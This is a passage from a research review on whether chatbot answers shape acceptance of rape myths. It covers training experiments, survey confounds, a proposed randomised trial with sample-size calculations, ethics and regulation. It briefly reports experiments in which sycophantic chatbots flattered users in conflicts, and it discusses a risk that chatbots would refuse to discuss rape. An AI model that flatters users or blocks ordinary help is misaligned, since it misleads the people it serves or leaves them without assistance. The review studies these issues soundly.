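One of the experiments on teaching deals with sexual consent itself. In *Talk it through*, an Oxford master's thesis, Gutenmacher (2025) randomly assigned 150 students in the United Kingdom to one of two courses on consent and sexual harassment. Of these, 76 took the standard online module that British universities use, and 74 covered equivalent material in conversation with an LLM chatbot. The students answered questionnaires before the course, immediately after it and two weeks later.

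Knowledge rose in both groups, but more in the chatbot group. The type of course accounted for about 3% of the variation (η² = 0.03, equivalent to a d of about 0.35). Students who used the chatbot were also more inclined to take further training (d = 0.29). With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for a simple difference of 0.29 would run from about −0.03 to 0.61, so there may be no real advantage. The students liked the two courses about equally.

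Attitude scores improved by a similar amount in both groups. This result is the most relevant to rape myths, but it is hard to interpret because Gutenmacher summarises the outcome as "attitude scores" without naming the scale. Better attitudes to consent could mean that students felt more comfortable asking a partner what they want, which is not a belief about rape. They could also mean that students stopped believing that someone who doesn't resist has agreed to sex, which would be a fall in myth acceptance.

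The lack of an untreated group is a bigger problem. As in the Turkish video study, scores may have improved because the students were answering the same questions again, or because the training made the expected answers obvious. The thesis can therefore show that the chatbot did about as well as the standard module, but not that either changed attitudes.

Even "about as well" is approximate, because a sample of 150 students can reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.46 or larger. Still, the chatbot improved knowledge more than the module did but showed no matching advantage on attitudes, which fits the null results of the mock trials. People may find it easier to learn what the law requires than to give up a belief about who deserves blame.

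### Practising how to step in

*Supporting Bystander Intervention Through Conversational AI*, by Bae, Trenfield and colleagues, reports two experiments that used a chatbot to train American undergraduates to intervene as bystanders. The experiments measured what students intended to do rather than what they believed. The chatbot, built on Anthropic's Claude, taught five ways to respond when someone is being mistreated: confront the person responsible, distract that person, get help, check on the target afterwards, or record and report what happened. It then described an incident, asked the student to suggest responses and commented on the suggestions.

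One comparison group wrote short journal entries about bystander intervention, and another only completed the surveys. The main measures were confidence about stepping in (from 0 to 100%) and willingness to do so (on a five-point scale).

Bae and colleagues aimed to recruit 300 students at one college for the first experiment but recruited 91. Only 38 completed the second survey, including nine from the chatbot group, and 16 completed the last one. Willingness increased by 0.44 points more in the chatbot group than in the survey-only group (p = 0.04), but confidence did not increase significantly more.

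The second experiment recruited 120 students online, 107 of whom completed the second survey. In contrast to the first experiment, confidence rose by 13 points more in the chatbot group than in the survey-only group (p = 0.01), but willingness did not rise significantly more. Neither experiment found a significant effect on what students said they had done, and neither confidence nor willingness improved significantly more in the chatbot group than among students who had kept a journal.

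The result for confidence is also hard to check. In the second experiment's table of averages, the survey-only group scored 69.5 after the training, slightly above the chatbot group's 69.1, but according to the text it scored well below. The table lists 57.6 for the journal group, so the survey-only and journal figures may have been swapped, which would roughly fit the text.

Bae and colleagues tested six outcomes at up to three time points against two comparison groups. With so many comparisons, a few significant results could easily arise by chance, especially when they differ between experiments. The experiments provide stronger evidence that students will practise with a chatbot than that the practice works.

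The practice scenarios were also fairly distant from rape myths. They covered racism, bullying, sexism and pressure to drink, and the researchers deliberately chose everyday incidents over severe ones such as sexual violence. A student could become more confident about challenging a friend's slur and still think that a drunk woman shares the blame for being assaulted.

In the earlier experiments on norms, men who learned that others rejected rape myths became less accepting of the myths themselves. The second bystander experiment measured a related perception, students' estimates of how many other students intervene. These estimates rose by 13 percentage points in the chatbot group, but they also rose in the survey-only group, and the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.08). It is therefore uncertain from this experiment whether a chatbot can change what people think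 their peers do. If it can, it might also be able to change what they think their peers believe about rape.

### A scripted chatbot in South Africa

The largest trial took place before ChatGPT existed. De Filippo, Bellatin and colleagues (*Effects of digital chatbot on gender attitudes*, 2023) recruited 19,643 women aged 18 to 24 in South Africa through Facebook advertisements in 2021. The women used WhatsApp, where a chatbot called ChattyCuz replied to users' answers with messages its designers had written in advance. Unlike an LLM, it could not compose new text.

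In one version, which worked like a game, ChattyCuz played an older cousin and led users through six modules on topics such as recognising unhealthy behaviour, finding someone to confide in and making a safety plan. A second version told the story of Sandiswa, a young woman in a troubled relationship, and asked users to help her decide what to do. A third gave general information about sex and puberty, and the remaining women only answered quizzes.

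The gender attitudes quiz had six items, including one on whether it is natural for a man to see other women while dating someone. The d values compare each version with the quiz-only group, and a higher value means more support for equality.

| Version | Women assigned | Answered the attitudes quiz | Answered the quiz at three months | Effect on gender attitudes (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quizzes only | 3,930 | 98% | 38% | – |
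| Sexual health information | 3,929 | 24% | 9% | 0.10 |
| Game | 5,891 | 60% | 19% | 0.29 |
| Story | 5,893 | 56% | 18% | 0.20 |

The effects for the game and the story were modest and stayed similar when De Filippo and colleagues adjusted for earlier attitudes, age and other characteristics. The uneven dropout is still a serious weakness, as it was in the experiment on transgender rights. Women in the quiz-only group answered the attitudes quiz on the day they joined, while the others answered it four days later, after using the chatbot. The women who kept using the chatbot through several days of messages about equal relationships may have been more open to the idea from the start.

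Three months later, about 55% of the women who had used the game reported violence by a partner in the past month, compared with 62% of the quiz-only group. The story had no such effect. This is the only experiment of this kind to find a difference in reported violence, but the comparison covers only 19% of one group and 38% of the other. Women whose partners check their phones might well abandon a chatbot about relationships. If they left the game more often than the quizzes, the game would appear to reduce violence even if it had done nothing.

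The survey questions are another reason for doubt. The reduction was mainly in psychological and technological abuse, which fell by about 8%. Physical or sexual violence fell by about 2%, which was not statistically significant. One of the technology questions asked whether a woman who had sent her boyfriend a sexual photo was afraid that he might share it. A chatbot that made women feel more secure could change their answers even if their partners behaved no differently.

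The trial's closest measure to rape myth acceptance was a secondary one, of whether women recognised unhealthy behaviour. For one item, women said whether they agreed that they understood why a boyfriend sometimes threatens to hurt them so that they "get in line". Agreeing excuses a threat of violence, much as a rape myth excuses rape. Scores could range from 6 to 18, with higher scores meaning better recognition. Women who had used the game averaged 15.5, those who had followed the story averaged 15.2, and those who had received only sexual health information averaged 14.8, but this last group had lost about three quarters of its members by the time of the attitudes quiz.

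De Filippo and colleagues therefore offer some evidence that phone messages can weaken excuses for a partner's violence, at least for a few days. Because people had written and checked every message, the trial resembles the earlier research on educational videos more than a test of today's chatbots. ChattyCuz could not flatter a user, misjudge an ambiguous story or invent a statistic. It also could not respond to reasons for self-blame that its writers had not foreseen, and the ability to do so may be the main advantage of an LLM.

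Trials of online programmes without chatbots have measured agreement with rape myths over longer periods. *Impacts of GlobalConsent, a Web-Based Social Norms Edutainment Program* describes a trial of RealConsent, an earlier American programme of six half-hour modules. Researchers randomly assigned 743 male undergraduates to RealConsent or to an online course on general health. Six months later, the men who had taken RealConsent agreed less with rape myths, and reported committing less sexual violence and stepping in more often to help others. Unlike the chatbot experiments, this trial measured young men's agreement with rape myths, used a comparison course on another subject and followed participants up months later.

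## What would show that chatbots cause a change in myth acceptance

The claim that chatbots increase acceptance of rape myths could mean that reading a myth-consistent answer makes people more accepting of them, or that ordinary chatbot use does, even though most of it has nothing to do with rape. An experiment that shows people a myth-consistent answer can test the first claim, but it can't establish the second, which also depends on how often users see such answers.

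### How a real effect can almost disappear

In this invented example, reading one answer that contains a rape myth raises a user's myth acceptance by 0.20 standard deviations, and the rise lasts. Of 10,000 chatbot users, 500 ask about sexual violence in a year, and 50 of them get an answer that contains a myth.

| Group | People | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Received a myth-consistent answer | 50 | 0.20 |
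| Asked about sexual violence | 500 | 0.02 |
| Used a chatbot | 10,000 | 0.001 |

The average effect shrinks as the group includes more people who never saw a myth. Detecting an average effect of 0.001 would take nearly 16 million people in each of two groups, so a study of ordinary use with a few thousand participants would almost certainly miss it. A headline saying that chatbots don't affect attitudes to rape would then be roughly true for the average user, but wrong about the 50 people who were affected.

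Those 50 are unlikely to be a random selection. Thorn's survey suggests that children turn to chatbots more often after online sexual interactions than after bullying, so the effect may fall mainly on people who have already been harmed.

How many people see an answer can matter more than how persuasive it is. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues this about online content in general, because audience size varies far more than persuasiveness. Suppose an answer that mildly plays down an assault raises myth acceptance by only 0.05, but half of the 500 people who ask get such an answer. The average effect across all users is then 0.00125, slightly more than that of the rarer, openly blaming answers.

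The example also leaves out how effects change over time. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual view of partisan media, that the effect of one exposure fades quickly but repeated exposures add up. In an experiment with 5,198 people in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot's effect on attitudes to immigration fell from 0.36 scale points immediately afterwards to 0.21 points five weeks later. If effects on rape myth acceptance follow the same pattern, a single answer matters less than the example assumes, and nightly role-play with a companion app could matter more.

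### Compared with what

*Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (Tappin) argues that the effect of using a chatbot also depends on what the person would have done otherwise. A girl whose nude photo is going round her school might have searched the web, asked a friend, posted on a forum or told nobody. If a chatbot tells her that she is not to blame but should be more careful in future, that is probably worse than what a trained helpline worker would say, but better than a friend asking why she sent the picture. The chatbot's answer could therefore leave her blaming herself more or less than she otherwise would, depending on what it replaced.

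Tappin applies this point to the experiments in which a sycophantic chatbot made people more certain that they were right in a personal conflict. In one of them, the researchers told the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as morally unacceptable. Without a sycophantic chatbot, few people in a quarrel would turn to one that condemns them. They would more likely talk to a friend, who might also take their side.

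On factual questions, the measured effect of using a chatbot has depended on the comparison group. Tappin describes experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety in which people who used ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, but did no better than people who searched the internet themselves.

Some survivors who confide in a chatbot would otherwise tell nobody. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 27% of American adults use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, and that 39% of these users have told it things they would not tell other people. Silence can be harmful, because a woman who blames herself for a rape and tells nobody will not hear anyone disagree. Nobody knows how often a chatbot replaces silence, a talk with a friend or a web search, and the mix will change as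 friends and search engines use AI more.

### Why audits and surveys leave both questions open

An audit can't show that chatbots change beliefs, because it has no readers whose beliefs could change. In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that finding manipulative language in an answer doesn't show that it influenced the user's decision.

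Most audits also assess one answer at a time. A chatbot might ask a woman on Monday how much she had drunk, on Tuesday whether the man could have misunderstood her, and on Wednesday whether she still likes him. An auditor might find each message acceptable on its own, though together they suggest that she was not raped. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) adds that many chatbots adapt to their users, so auditors may get different answers from those real users get.

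If an experiment showed that a certain kind of chatbot answer increases victim blame, Ibrahim and colleagues' argument implies that auditors could then treat such answers as a reasonable proxy for the harm.

Surveys can show whether chatbot users and non-users differ in myth acceptance, but they can't easily show why. Research on pornography has had the same problem for decades. The 2025 survey *Predictors for Acceptance of Sexual Aggression Myths Among People Using Cyberporn*, by Ben Brahim, Vera Cruz and colleagues, covered 1,557 adults who had watched online pornography in the previous six months and measured myth acceptance with a short version of the AMMSA. People with more compulsive (hard to control) use accepted more myths (r = 0.27 among men and 0.25 among women). The analysis did not cover how much pornography people watched, and everyone in the sample watched some, so the result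 provides little evidence about the effect of watching more or of watching any.

Men who found scenes of humiliation more arousing also accepted more rape myths. This could be because men learn the myths from pornography, but Ben Brahim and colleagues consider it equally plausible that people who already accept the myths are more easily aroused by such scenes. Men who thought pornography morally wrong also accepted more myths (r = 0.20), which exposure alone doesn't readily explain. Traditional views about sex might account for both the disapproval and the myth acceptance.

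Friends are another possible cause. *Perceived peer norms, not porn use, associated with negative views of women* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of college men in which negative attitudes to women were most strongly linked to the belief that friends approved of pornography depicting rape, and less strongly to the men's own viewing habits.

Ben Brahim and colleagues also cite a 1995 meta-analysis in which pornography was associated with myth acceptance in experiments but not in other studies. Exposure may have a real effect that ordinary use dilutes, or the artificial conditions of a laboratory may explain the difference. A 2021 meta-analysis did find a positive association, especially for violent pornography.

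Users and non-users of a companion app can differ widely in myth acceptance even if the app changes nobody's beliefs, because men who already accept rape myths may be more likely to use it. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 men strongly accept rape myths, and that 60 of these 200 use the app, compared with 80 of the other 800. A survey would then find strong acceptance among 43% of users and 16% of non-users. Such selection is plausible. PsyPost's *Sexist men show a greater interest in robosexuality, study finds* describes a study in which hostile sexism predicted men's interest in sexual relationships with hypothetical robots, which could not have caused the sexism.

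No published survey appears to have measured both companion-app use and rape myth acceptance. The closest is a student paper from Durham University, *Digital companions* (Arvidsson, 2026), which surveyed 401 British men aged 18 to 25. Men who related to AI more as a companion or friend had higher hostile sexism scores (r = 0.44), and the link remained after adjustment for benevolent sexism and a sense of entitlement. Arvidsson suggests that men who see relationships with women as adversarial may like a companion that is predictable and easy to control. That would be a selection effect, but the survey can't rule out that the companion made the men more sexist.

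Surveys of romantic AI use have the same weakness. *Researcher Examines Use of AI in Young Adults' Romantic Lives* (Dwyer, 2026) reports on about 360 Americans aged 18 to 21 who used AI for romantic companionship. For some of them, this use was related to less healthy beliefs about romance, but the lead researcher, Rebecca Ortiz, does not say that the use caused the beliefs.

Questioning people before they start using an app, and again later, would show whether users already accepted more myths than non-users. It would not rule out other causes, such as a painful break-up that led a man both to download the app and to resent women.

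Researchers could also link surveys to records of real conversations, as some have done to study the emotional wellbeing of ChatGPT users. This would identify who had received a myth-consistent answer. But companies control the records, the subject is very private, and the answer depends partly on the question. A woman who already blames herself may describe her rape in a way that makes a myth-consistent answer more likely, so her self-blame would be a cause of the answer as well as a possible result.

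### The missing trial

To test the effect of a myth-consistent answer, researchers could randomly assign adults to four groups that all read the same ambiguous case. In one possible case, Leah and Tom share a taxi after an office party. She is drunk and says she is tired, then lies still while he has sex with her. The next morning she texts to thank him for getting her home. Participants would then discuss the case with a chatbot or write about it on their own.

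| Group | What participants get |
|---|---|
| Myth-consistent | The chatbot suggests that Leah's drinking and her friendly text make rape unlikely |
| Neutral | The chatbot summarises the events and gives no opinion |
| Corrective | The chatbot explains that neither drinking nor a friendly text amounts to consent |
| No chatbot | Participants write down their own thoughts for the same length of time |

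Unlike some of the experiments on norms and sycophancy, this design has a neutral group, which lets researchers measure the harm done by the myth separately from the benefit of the correction. Comparing neutral and corrective answers also tests the least visible kind of reinforcement, in which a vague answer leaves a myth in place. A fifth group that used a search engine would show more about how chatbots compare with a real alternative, but the study would need more participants.

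The answers must all describe the same events, so that participants don't mistake a myth for new evidence, as readers in the Kobe Bryant experiment may have done. The myth-consistent answers should be no cruder than those real chatbots have given in audits, because the effect of exaggerated answers would reveal little about the effect of ordinary ones. The chatbot may also drift from its assigned position in a live conversation, so coders who don't know which group each participant was in should check the transcripts.

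Participants should then judge cases they have not discussed with the chatbot. This would show whether it has changed only their verdict on Leah or how they judge cases more generally.

The trial needs a myth acceptance scale, preferably the AMMSA because it is less prone to floor effects, and separate ratings of victim blame and perpetrator blame. *The Effect of Gender Role Expectations, Sexism, and Rape Myth Acceptance* includes an Australian study in which myth acceptance correlated at 0.46 with victim blame and −0.33 with perpetrator blame. In a Canadian study, the correlations were 0.63 and −0.41. Participants could also say whether Leah was raped and what they would tell her if she were a friend.

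Researchers should measure myth acceptance at least a week before the conversation, among unrelated questionnaires, so that participants don't connect the two. They should measure it again right after the conversation and several weeks later. To limit demand effects, they could present the trial as a test of how useful chatbots are and ask participants at the end what they thought it was about. They could also tell a random subset which result the researchers expected. If those participants answer much like the others, a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the main result.

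The second study in *Sexism and Feminist Conspiracy Beliefs*, mentioned earlier, used a similar design. It randomly exposed some people to feminist conspiracy theories, then examined whether sexist participants came to believe them and whether that belief went with higher rape myth acceptance. Replacing the conspiracy material with a chatbot's answers would be a small change.

### How many people it would need

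For a simple comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes for testing differences in an unpaired t-test* gives 393 people per group for d = 0.2 and 1,568 for d = 0.1, since halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed.

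A pre-test reduces the required sample size, n, because it accounts for differences that existed before the conversation. If scores before and after have a correlation of r, researchers can multiply n by (1 − r²), as Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019) explain in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*.

| Correlation between pre-test and outcome | People per group for d = 0.2 | People per group for d = 0.1 |
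|---|---|---|
| No pre-test | 393 | 1,568 |
| 0.5 | 295 | 1,176 |
| 0.7 | 201 | 800 |
| 0.8 | 142 | 565 |

The right correlation to assume between baseline and follow-up scores is uncertain. In the studies that introduced the AMMSA scale, scores taken weeks apart correlated at 0.67 to 0.88. But in 20 health trials, Walters and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.50 between the first measurement and later ones, and it was lower at longer intervals. Those trials measured things such as pain and depression, which probably change more than beliefs about rape do. A value of 0.8 therefore seems reasonable for a follow-up within weeks but optimistic for one after a year.

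At 0.8, the trial needs four groups of 565, or 2,260 people. If 30% fail to return for the follow-up, researchers must recruit about 3,230. At 0.5, they would need to recruit about 6,720. Chatbot experiments on politics and conspiracy theories have had samples in the range of 3,230, so cost alone doesn't explain why nobody has run the trial.

It would be a mistake to plan for an effect as large as the one in the Bryant experiment, a d of about 1.0, which would suggest that 17 people per group are enough. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, warns that published effects tend to be too large and that small pilot studies are nearly useless for estimating them. If the effect also faded over five weeks as much as the one on immigration did, detecting what remained would take about three times as many people as detecting the initial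 effect.

Survivors need a separate analysis, since a rape myth may affect someone judging Leah differently from someone who recognises her own experience in the story. If a fifth of the 2,260 participants were survivors, or 113 per group, and the correlation were 0.8, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.22 or larger among survivors. To show that survivors reacted differently from other people, the two effects would have to differ by about 0.25. A trial that recruited 565 survivors per group could detect smaller effects among them, but it would also expose many more survivors to material that might hurt them.

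### The ethics of exposing people to myths

In the myth-consistent group, researchers would deliberately suggest to 565 people that a woman's drinking makes it doubtful that she was raped. If the chatbot increased myth acceptance, the experiment would have made some participants' views worse. This is partly defensible because psychologists have already done something similar with news articles and courtroom arguments, and participants encounter these myths in daily life. But a chatbot may be more persuasive than an article because it can answer each person's doubts.

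Survivors need particular protection. Some don't call what happened to them rape, so researchers should identify them by asking about specific acts. Ben Brahim and colleagues asked such questions in an anonymous questionnaire, with informed consent and a right to withdraw, and reported no adverse events. This is reassuring about the questions, but it doesn't show that survivors can safely be told the victim may be at fault.

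Researchers could assign survivors only to the three groups that do not receive myth-consistent answers. The researchers would then learn whether a corrective answer reduces survivors' self-blame, but not how much a myth-consistent answer increases it. That seems an acceptable loss. All participants should know before they agree to take part that the study concerns sexual violence, and should be able to stop at any point and reach a support service.

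The debriefing would have to correct the myths as well as explain the experiment. Corrections worked in the conspiracy experiments, but nobody has shown that they work for rape myths promoted by a chatbot, so the trial should measure myth acceptance again after the debriefing.

To test whether the myth's effect lasts five weeks, researchers would have to delay debriefing and leave the myth uncorrected for that time, during which a participant might serve on a jury or respond to a friend who says she was raped. Researchers should instead correct the myth the same day and follow only the other groups in the usual way. The trial then couldn't show whether the myth's harm lasts, though it could still show whether the benefit of a correction does.

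Some studies avoid the problem by using no myths. *Functional Support from AI* (2026) asked people aged 18 to 24 to compare chatbot replies to scenarios such as sexual abuse and non-consensual image sharing. The replies differed in the kind of support they offered, such as information or emotional support. A trial could similarly compare only neutral and corrective answers, and measure myth acceptance. If the corrective answers lowered acceptance, the trial would show that a chatbot can change beliefs about sexual violence, but not that a myth-consistent answer raises acceptance by as much, or at all.

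A change to a chatbot could also serve as a natural experiment, in which researchers study an event they did not arrange. According to the website Sex and Psychology, the makers of Replika reinstated its erotic role-play after a period without it, and long-time users found the new version tamer. Researchers who were already surveying Replika users could have compared how their myth acceptance changed with how it changed among users of an app that stayed the same. If, hypothetically, average myth acceptance fell from 3.00 to 2.90 among Replika users and from 3.00 to 2.96 among the others, the estimated effect of the change to Replika would be a fall of 0.06 points.

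This estimate would be wrong if the most sexist users left when the role-play became tamer, or if news coverage of the change affected users' answers. A company could produce better evidence by giving an update to randomly chosen users first and surveying everyone. The effect would still be diluted unless the survey concentrated on people who discuss sexual violence or use role-play.

The most direct way to test the effect of ordinary chatbot use would be to pay a randomly chosen group to stop using chatbots for a while, as researchers have done with social media. Nautilus' *AI Might Not Harm Us in the Way You Think* reports a researcher's view that denying people a technology in a long-term trial would be unethical. A month without chatbots is easier to defend, but in the dilution example only about four of the 10,000 users would get a myth-consistent answer in that time.

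### Whether to act before proof

Lawmakers and companies have to decide what to do without this evidence. In Live Science's *AI chatbots are turbocharging violence against women and girls*, Yvonne McDermott Rees, who co-wrote *Invisible No More*, argues for regulation now. She compares chatbots with "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. She writes that by the time governments moved to ban those apps, their use had become normal and widespread.

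McDermott Rees wants a criminal offence for those who release a chatbot that people can easily use to abuse women, if they took no reasonable steps to prevent such abuse. She also wants laws that require risk assessments and prompt action when a company learns of harm. She argues that companies cannot simply blame users for misuse, because some companion apps offer rape as a ready-made option.

Some of her examples don't depend on changes in attitude. In Massachusetts, James Florence used chatbots to impersonate a woman in sexual conversations with strangers, and set one up to invite people to the woman's home. This harmed her regardless of what the strangers thought about rape. This case supports rules against impersonation and stalking, but it is not evidence that role-play makes users accept rape myths.

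The case for waiting is strongest where a rule could leave survivors worse off. If a company faced penalties for any sentence consistent with a rape myth, it might make its chatbot refuse to discuss rape, leaving some users with nobody else they were willing to ask. Most studies of chatbots' advice to survivors have found it accurate, so refusals would remove a lot of useful help along with the bad answers. Designers might also remove harmless fiction and legal advice.

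The law can require a comparison. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques that cause significant harm by leading people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. Tappin notes that the Act doesn't define "otherwise", so a court would have to decide whether to compare the chatbot with no chatbot, a different chatbot or the person's other sources of advice.

One argument for changing how chatbots answer survivors needs no evidence about attitudes. If a woman tells a chatbot that she was raped and it replies that she should not have been drinking, the reply itself harms her, even if she rejects it and her myth acceptance score stays the same. A helpline would not wait for a trial before retraining or dismissing a volunteer who said this to callers. On this view, an audit showing that a chatbot gives such answers is enough to justify changing it.

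This argument is convincing for disclosures of abuse, but it doesn't cover everything critics object to. A role-play between an adult and an invented character involves no real victim who could be blamed, and a lawyer who asks for weaknesses in a case is asking for reasons to doubt the accuser. Objections to these uses depend much more on how the text affects the user or other people.

The evidence required should also depend on the remedy. A company can instruct its chatbot to tell survivors plainly that they are not to blame, test whether it still answers their questions, and reverse the change if it doesn't. A prison sentence is much harder to reverse. It would be reasonable to change the chatbot's instructions now and to require better evidence for criminal penalties that rest only on a supposed effect on attitudes. But lawmakers can't reasonably insist on a randomised trial of lasting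 harm, because researchers would have to leave people misled to run one.

State chatbot laws could provide another natural experiment if they change what chatbots write about sexual violence and take effect at different times in different states. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in American state legislatures this year, 16 of which became law. Researchers would need to start measuring myth acceptance before the laws take effect.
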